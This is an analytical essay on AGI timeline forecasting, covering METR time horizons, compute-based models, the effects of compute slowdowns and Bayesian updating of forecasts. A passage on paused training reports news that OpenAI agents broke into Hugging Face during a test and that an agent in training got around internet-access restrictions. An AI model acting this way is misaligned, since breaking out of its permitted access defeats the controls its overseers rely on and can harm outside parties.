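Progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and rarely involve other people. A computer can also usually check the answers. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Even in programming, code that passes the tests can still need a lot of work, as METR found when it reviewed code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

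The task set is also running out of difficult problems. Only a few dozen tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR estimated many of those times instead of measuring them. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, too few harder ones remain to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Measurements above 16 hours therefore can't show whether the trend has continued since the spring of 2026. Longer tasks would help, but paying several experts to spend a month on the same problem is expensive.

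METR's horizons also differ from Cotra's, so METR's results don't rule out her short-horizon anchor. Alexander concludes from those results that a requirement based on a horizon of seconds is "ruled out", because models can already do much longer tasks and still fall short of AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before it gets feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every step, might go on to complete tasks that take people days. Cotra considered that skills learned over short periods might carry over to longer ones.

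### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses METR's measurements rather than biology to estimate the requirement. In the model it released in December 2025, the first main milestone is an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The group estimates how time horizons grow with effective compute and extrapolates that relationship to the horizon such an AI would need. The model then simulates how automated programming, and later automated research, would speed up further progress.

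The choice of target is largely a matter of judgment. Alexander reports that the team thought AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to seriously speed up its own development. He adds that the equivalent horizon on METR's graph might be completely different, since METR's tasks are neater than real projects. If an AI needed a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks to do a month of real work, the target would be about seven doublings further away, which would add more than two years at four months per doubling.

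The shape of the curve is just as important. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may be easier than the early ones. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. After 40 months, the formula gives an infinite horizon. The group allows for such acceleration, but the data can't yet distinguish it from a temporary burst of progress following the first reasoning models.

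Changes to the model have moved the date in both directions. The December version put full automation of programming a few years later than the group's earlier model, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then adopted a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for time horizons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Neither change involved a new estimate of the brain's computing power or a new kind of chip.

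### The input that drives each date

| Model | What it dates | Input with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | When someone can afford to train transformative AI | Growth in effective compute, especially from algorithms |
| Davidson | When AI can do all cognitive tasks | The same growth, followed by the requirement for full automation |
| *GATE* | The rising share of tasks that AI does | Probably the compute required for full automation, which the user chooses |
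| AI Futures | When AI can replace a leading company's programmers | The time horizon required, and whether doublings get faster |

For Davidson's model, the clearest evidence is Crox's test, in which replacing the growth rates moved the date from 2043 to 2030 without a new estimate of the brain. For GATE, the ranking is an inference from how the model works. In the invented example above, raising the requirement for full automation from 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP would spread the same tasks over 11 orders of magnitude instead of eight, so full automation would take 9.4 years instead of 6.8.

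These four models are not independent forecasts. Davidson built on Cotra's work, GATE uses the same idea of effective compute, and the AI Futures model links time horizons to it. Even a simple extension of METR's trend relies indirectly on computing growth, because companies achieved the recent doublings while rapidly increasing the compute they used for training and inference. Similar dates from several models are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and a slowdown in computing growth would probably make all of the dates too early.

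## What would a slowdown in computing growth do to the forecasts?

Slower growth in computing could delay AGI in two ways. Companies would train smaller models than current trends suggest, and researchers would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A forecast that extrapolates algorithmic efficiency separately from hardware includes only the first delay.

### How slower compute growth slows algorithms

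Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built both effects into a model of METR's time horizons. They divide a company's research compute into training compute, which produces finished models, and experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The time horizon depends on effective compute:

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

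These growth rates are logarithmic, so quadrupling each year is twice as fast as doubling. γ is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same methods.

The second equation links algorithms to experiments:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute.

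λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but each one would take longer than the last.

If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. The next table uses the two estimates above to compare this model with one in which algorithms keep improving at their past pace regardless of compute.

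| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | Keeps getting longer | 14 months |

The delay to a milestone is the number of doublings left when the slowdown begins, multiplied by the extra time each one takes. In the second row, where each doubling takes seven months longer, a milestone two doublings away would come 14 months late, and one six doublings away would come about three and a half years late.

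Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by only two years, or by seven if extra compute helps less as models get larger. The largest models fell slightly below the trend, which is some evidence that it does.

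The model leaves out human researchers, but including them changes little. Halving compute growth would then reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

These dates are out of date because they assume that horizons double every seven months. At the more recent doubling time of 4.2 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A one-year horizon would need fewer than two more doublings after the start of 2028, so halving the growth rate would delay it by about seven months.

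The faster trend is also evidence against the model. Time horizons began doubling much faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but outsiders saw no comparable jump in compute growth. Growth in time horizons can therefore change for reasons other than compute, at least for a few years.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the need for experiments limits progress in algorithms, which rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. The opposite view is that large numbers of AI researchers could keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early.

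Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, progress eventually reaches a maximum speed however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in FLOP, the estimate was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace it. When they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory,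 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour could not replace such experiments at all.

The data can't show which of these answers is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs using only 10% of research and development compute and experiments using the rest. An error in this ratio would affect the second result most, because that result depends on the number of large experiments.

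Tom Davidson makes the case for progress on fixed hardware in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a standard economic formula in which labour and compute have equal weight. With unlimited labour and fixed compute, the greatest possible speed-up is

2^(1/|ρ|),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of compute holds back research. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Critics at Epoch AI had used −0.4, based on American manufacturing, which limits the speed-up to about sixfold. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely. At −0.2 the limit is 32-fold, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000-fold.

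Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a certain ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson answers that the world could run fewer of these over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an absolute limit, but it doesn't show that labour can replace compute indefinitely, since companies were also hiring many more researchers.

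Even if labour can fully replace compute, progress will speed up only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. Anson Ho and Whitfill estimated this return in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms, while research compute grew by 1.3 and labour by 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the return is

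1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.

The return is just below 1, so progress would gradually slow. If AI could increase only the labour part, the return would fall by another factor of three, to about 0.3, and progress would slow much sooner.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar central estimate of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware occurs in 49% of its simulations. That figure is too high as an overall probability because the model doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments. Davidson, who allowed for such a shortage, estimated a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could increase 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

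A laboratory could most directly test how much research progress depends on compute and labour by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. Another option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

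A less controlled test of whether AI labour can replace experiments may already be under way. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. If AI labour can replace experiments, algorithms should soon improve much faster without a matching rise in compute. If they don't, the sceptics' case becomes stronger. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that outsiders might miss even a doubling of its speed.

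### Memory, factories, electricity and money

Computing capacity can grow very fast even during a shortage. The shortages of memory and packaging that Epoch AI found in 2025 held back chip production, but installed capacity still tripled that year.

Chip factories seem likely to limit training runs later. A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that they could make enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If the largest run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and that amount grows fivefold a year, it would reach the central estimate in 4.7 years, around 2030. The study also estimated that electricity would limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which this trend would reach in early 2029.

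A shortage would affect companies unequally. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of existing compute. If a laboratory started with 10% of the world's compute and quadrupled its own each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it could continue for almost five years before it needed all the compute in the world. The record for the largest training run could therefore keep rising for some time after growth in world capacity had slowed.

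Electricity is harder to redistribute because a very large site needs power in one place. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for five years, a record of one gigawatt would grow to 64 gigawatts, equal to more than a tenth of average American electricity consumption. The trend probably can't last that long, but companies can spread a training run over several sites, so the power available at one site is not a firm limit on the size of a run.

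Local opposition may matter sooner than the total supply of power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition in the first quarter of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion. A developer can sometimes build elsewhere, so these figures don't show how much computing capacity the world lost.

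Epoch AI has argued that growth will slow before it reaches these physical limits. Investors could pay for much larger projects, but they don't know how much those will earn, so they are likely to invest in stages and wait for the results of each stage. Larger projects also take longer to build. For example, compute that grows fivefold a year takes 1.4 years to grow tenfold. If longer construction added a year to each tenfold increase, growth would fall to about 2.6-fold a year. Chip sales don't clearly show such a slowdown yet.

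Longer training runs are another source of growth that will run out. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake one that is still training. At the current rate, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Training compute that had been growing fivefold a year would then grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies added chips faster.

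Funding could become a limit at any time, because it depends on what investors expect. If a laboratory quadruples its compute every year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, its spending must grow 2.7-fold annually. If its revenue triples every year, the share spent on compute falls slightly. If revenue only doubles, that share rises by a third each year, and a company that started at 60% would be spending all its revenue on compute in less than two years.

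OpenAI disputes that this is a problem. It has published a graph in which its compute and revenue both tripled every year, and argues that better models bring in the money for more compute. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the numbers in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of his essays, but thinks it more likely that rising revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If Ord is right, a company that bought ten times as much compute in a year could not expect ten times the revenue.

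So far, laboratories have funded most of their spending with outside investment. The large technology companies that build data centres can borrow to keep building once their spending exceeds their cash flow, but this makes them more dependent on lenders who believe the spending will pay off.

### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

Ord's main argument would apply even if the supply of chips kept growing. He thinks each extra unit of compute will produce less progress than before. Under the standard relationship between training compute and prediction error, halving the error takes about 20 doublings of compute, a millionfold increase. Companies have kept up steady progress only by increasing compute exponentially.

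Ord sees three ways to use more compute, each with its own limit. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, is running out of good text. Reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, and in February 2026 Ord thought it had room for roughly a hundredfold increase. Extra inference makes every use of the model more expensive. He expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He accepts that a new way to use compute could prevent this, as reasoning models did after 2024.

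Part of his case rests on the charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

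Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these charts contain few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and that training methods have probably improved since. It also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

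Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere, so costs may fall more slowly for real work.

This reply is strong on how fast automation spreads after AI learns to do a task, but weaker on how soon AI learns new tasks, since the first model to do something may still be extremely expensive. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises this problem for long tasks and finds moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced is rising for the best models.

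Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion about the same trend. It compared the cost of AI with the cost of paying a person for tasks at each model's 50% time horizon, and found that the ratio had not risen in successive leading models. When it limited spending on AI to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. Longer tasks take more compute for an agent and more hours for a person, so the rising cost of AI is a problem for automation only if it grows faster than the human cost.

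Redwood's result is good evidence that rising inference spending did not drive past progress on METR's tasks. It doesn't address Ord's concern about the future of reinforcement learning, or about work whose results are hard to check. His prediction is also about 2027 and later, so continued fast progress in 2026 doesn't refute it.

### When companies don't use their chips

Forecasts based on installed capacity assume that companies will use it to develop better models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and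 security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and any work in which the models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

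These decisions did not reduce the number of chips installed, so a count of H100 equivalents would have shown no slowdown. Satellite images have the same weakness, because they can confirm the size of a data centre but not what its chips are doing. Forecasters could learn more from the price of renting chips. A shortage pushes it up, while a widespread pause should push it down, unless companies use the spare chips to serve customers.

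After a pause, a company can also recover some of the lost time by using chips it added in the meantime, an advantage it doesn't gain from a shortage. If it stops training for six months while its capacity keeps doubling every nine months, it restarts with 1.6 times as many chips. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes 57, so the finished model is about five months late instead of six. Short pauses like those in August should have little effect on a forecast for 2030, but a long pause, or a law that limited training, could matter more than any shortage of memory.

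### Which work would a slowdown delay most?

A slowdown would probably most delay the automation of work that needs long periods of reliable effort, such as running a research project or managing a large software system for a year. Today's models are furthest from doing this work dependably, so more of the remaining progress would come after the slowdown began. The same applies to AGI, and AGI forecasts are also more sensitive to the dispute about AI researchers because they depend on many more years of better algorithms.

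Automation would also be vulnerable in jobs where computing is a large part of the cost. If an agent uses $30 of computing to do a job that a person does for $50, a shortage that doubled the price of computing would raise that $30 to $60 and make the person cheaper. For the insurer in the earlier example, tripling the price of the model would raise the cost of a claim only from $7.50 to $8.50, still less than the clerk's $10.

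Machines could keep taking over simple claims, routine customer calls, first drafts and much everyday programming even if computing growth slowed, because existing models already do much of this work. The cost of using these models would probably keep falling too. If the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year and hardware contributes a factor of 1.49, other improvements contribute a factor of roughly three to seven. Some of those improvements also need compute, but companies could use many of them on the chips they already have. A pause in training might even speed up this kind of automation if it freed more chips to serve customers.

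Physical work falls somewhere in between. Slower chip development would delay robots that must run large models on board, but it would have little effect on the shortage of training data or the limits of robot hands. Warehouses could still adopt robots that work with existing hardware, while a general household robot, which also needs better judgment, would probably take longer.

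## How far should one new signal move a forecast?

News about chips, training methods and benchmark records arrives almost every week, so a forecaster needs a rule for how much each item should count. Probability theory supplies one, which requires estimating how likely the news was if the forecast will come true and how likely it was if it won't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by a chosen year. A company then reports a new chip that trains large models unexpectedly cheaply. The forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance of appearing by now if AGI will arrive by that year, and a 30% chance if it won't. In 100 imaginary worlds, AGI arrives in time in 20, and the chip result appears in 12 of those. AGI doesn't arrive in time in the other 80, and the result appears in 24 of them. Since the result has appeared, only these 36 worlds remain possible, and the forecast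 becomes

12 ÷ (12 + 24) = 33%.

The same rule is quicker to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if AGI is coming ÷ chance if it isn't).

A 20% chance of AGI is odds of 1 to 4. If a signal is twice as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't, seeing that signal doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

The forecast also has to fall if the result does not appear. It is missing in 8 of the 20 worlds where AGI arrives in time and in 56 of the other 80, so the chance of AGI arriving in time falls to 8 ÷ 64, or 12.5%. Before the news, the forecast has a 36% chance of rising to 33% and a 64% chance of falling to 12.5%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two outcomes average 20%, which is the current forecast. Someone who expects, on average, to raise a forecast later should therefore raise it now.

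### Expected results and shared causes

How far a signal should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the signal is if the predicted event will happen than if it won't, and has little to do with how impressive the signal is. All the probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts from a forecast of 20%.

| Signal | Chance if AGI is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
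|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising chip result | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| New chip on its published schedule | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Very rare breakthrough | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

A chip that ships on schedule moves the forecast by only one point, even if it is twice as fast as the last one, because nearly everyone expected it. If it failed to ship, the forecast would drop by nine points. Nvidia's Rubin chips, for example, arrived in the year the company had announced, so forecasters learned very little from their arrival.

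Forecasters should not treat signals with a common cause as independent. Suppose the first model trained on the surprising chip sets a benchmark record. A forecaster who treated the record as independent of the chip, and as twice as likely if AGI is coming, would raise the forecast from 33% to 50%. But the cheaper chip made a record likely whether or not AGI is coming. If the chance of a record after the chip was 90% when AGI is coming and 80% when it isn't, the forecast should rise only to 36%. The 14-point difference comes from counting the chip twice.

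Forecasters have to estimate the chances they put into the rule. If the chip result had a 50% chance of appearing even without AGI, instead of 30%, the forecast would rise only to 23%. Nobody can look up the correct chance, because AGI has never arrived. The calculation is still useful because it requires an estimate of how likely the same news would be without AGI, which people easily forget to consider.

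### How the forecasts have moved

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times. Portfolio gives these dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
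| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 in 2024. Sarma and colleagues cite an older finding that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The researchers in these surveys didn't keep AGI a fixed number of years away, although their latest answer falls within that range.

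Some of the movement between surveys may reflect changes in who answered. The first three surveys asked nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the respondents differed. Their number rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, when Grace and colleagues widened the sample from two publication venues to six. In the latest round, only 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them, so they don't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 and 2026.

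Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, shows a larger shift. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's question list showed October 2032 in July 2026. These dates are not directly comparable with the surveys because Metaculus needs conditions that someone can check, and its conditions are easier to meet than HLMI.

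The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited to measuring changes of mind because it questions many of the same people repeatedly. It includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of people moved by no more than one point, a modest change for a period in which AI improved quickly.

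In spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are easy to misread because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

The question also concerns what panelists will say, which isn't quite the same as what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported an answer of this kind as an ordinary probability. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after readers criticized it. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, since an expert could be certain of rapid progress and still expect most colleagues to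 deny it.

Individual forecasters can move their dates both later and earlier within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. His group then shortened its estimates in spring 2026. By November it had published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. One reversal doesn't prove a mistake, because good forecasts sometimes change direction. But a forecaster whose dates regularly moved later and then earlier again would probably be giving each new result too much weight.

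### Which kind of news caused the shifts?

New abilities seem to have moved forecasts most. The forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets have often shifted rapidly after major model releases. Faster growth in time horizons, which also measure ability, contributed to the AI Futures Project's shorter estimates in spring 2026.

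Architecture news on its own seems to have had little effect on forecasts. Researchers had ample evidence of the transformer's generality by 2022, yet the forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. Other news from those years could have pushed the date later, so the small change doesn't prove that researchers ignored the transformer.

It is hard to find a forecast that clearly shifted after hardware news. The best-known correction based on hardware and algorithms was to Cotra's biological anchors forecast, and it came from several years of data rather than an announcement. Forecasters may be right not to react to such news, because they can use published plans to account for most new chips in advance.

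None of these comparisons shows causation. A new model usually combines more chips, better training methods and new abilities, and the surveys didn't show which of them changed people's minds. A panel could find out by showing a new result to a randomly chosen half of its members before asking all of them for a forecast date.

### How accurate were recent forecasts?

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, provides one of the clearest tests. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to make forecasts for the end of that year. Many of them were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column of the next table divides the predicted change by the actual change, so a perfect forecast would be 100%.

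| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Predicted ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
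| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 890% |

The forecasts of revenue and public concern were further off, in proportion, than any forecast of a benchmark score. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. But benchmark scores have a maximum, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, and revenue doesn't. The predicted rise on Cybench was also only a little over half the actual rise, which is not much better than the revenue forecast.

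Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct total would have given only $19.2 billion.

The programming forecast may have been better than it looks. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, but OpenAI later examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score only about 84% unless it had already seen the expected solutions. Whether scores reached the forecast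 88% therefore depended on the test's faults as well as on programming ability.

Participants also did poorly at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity risk would rise, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. On the usual scoring rule, which squares the error in each probability, answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the largest error was on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which are a serious danger.

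In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at that rate, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the project moved that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

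The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and seven of them concerned compute, so the compute predictions were probably closer to schedule than most of the others. The project judged that most of its descriptions of events were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and struggle to find many users. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but the lead was at most two months. The project graded its own work, and it had more room to be generous with descriptions than with numbers.

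The AI Digest survey underestimated revenue, while Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* overestimated it. According to *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, AI met the essay's benchmark predictions but revenue was behind, with Anthropic at roughly $19 to 20 billion a year in spring 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that this figure had more than tripled by the end of July. Even a few months can therefore change whether a revenue forecast looks too high or too low.

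In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a more consistent error. It concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. A later question shows how this can happen. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every seven months, much slower than the recent trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

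Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress. Only the AI experts improved in the second year. The AI Digest participants did better on most benchmarks, perhaps because they had followed the field closely and already expected rapid progress.

The Institute's experts could still be right to put AGI around 2050. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far away, because the benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

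### RAND's indicators and triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose deciding in advance what evidence should make planners reconsider a forecast. They suggest tracking AI's performance on unfamiliar problems, the share of AI research it performs, its measurable economic value, investment in computing, and abilities that matter for national security. For example, forecasts of a late AGI should lose credibility if AI systems complete weeks-long software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

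Both need more exact definitions. Suppose a project of several weeks means 80 hours of skilled work, and time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months from their levels in March 2026. An AI system would then complete such projects half the time by about January 2027, but 80% of the time only by about November 2027. A planner could reasonably choose either date, so it would be better to set the required success rate before the results come in.

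Measuring the share of AI research that AI has automated is harder still. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise this work, so the figure may not match what Sarma and colleagues mean by "substantially automated". *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence is patchy information that companies choose to release.

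Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and many demanding benchmarks without any single result causing a dramatic change in policy. Their triggers fit this warning if crossing one only requires planners to review their assumptions. But planners can then review a forecast and decide to change nothing. Writing down beforehand the probability they would adopt if the event occurred, as in the worked example, would make that harder.

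They rate trends in computing, investment and the general movement towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, and give low ratings to exact dates and economic forecasts. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they have predicted anything. They call surveys, markets and computing models independent methods, which seems too strong, since they also acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives that can cause the same errors. Companies also buy chips partly because they believe forecasts of rapid progress, so a forecaster who counts the investment and the belief separately is counting the same evidence twice, as with the chip and the benchmark record.

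GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of the RAND report, as its authors disclose. Human reviewers had to correct invented references and outdated claims, but some errors remain. For example, one passage describes the HLMI question in the AI Impacts survey using the easier definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict, although models from three of those companies drafted it. The proposals still make sense on their own, but the report's figures are worth checking against the original sources.

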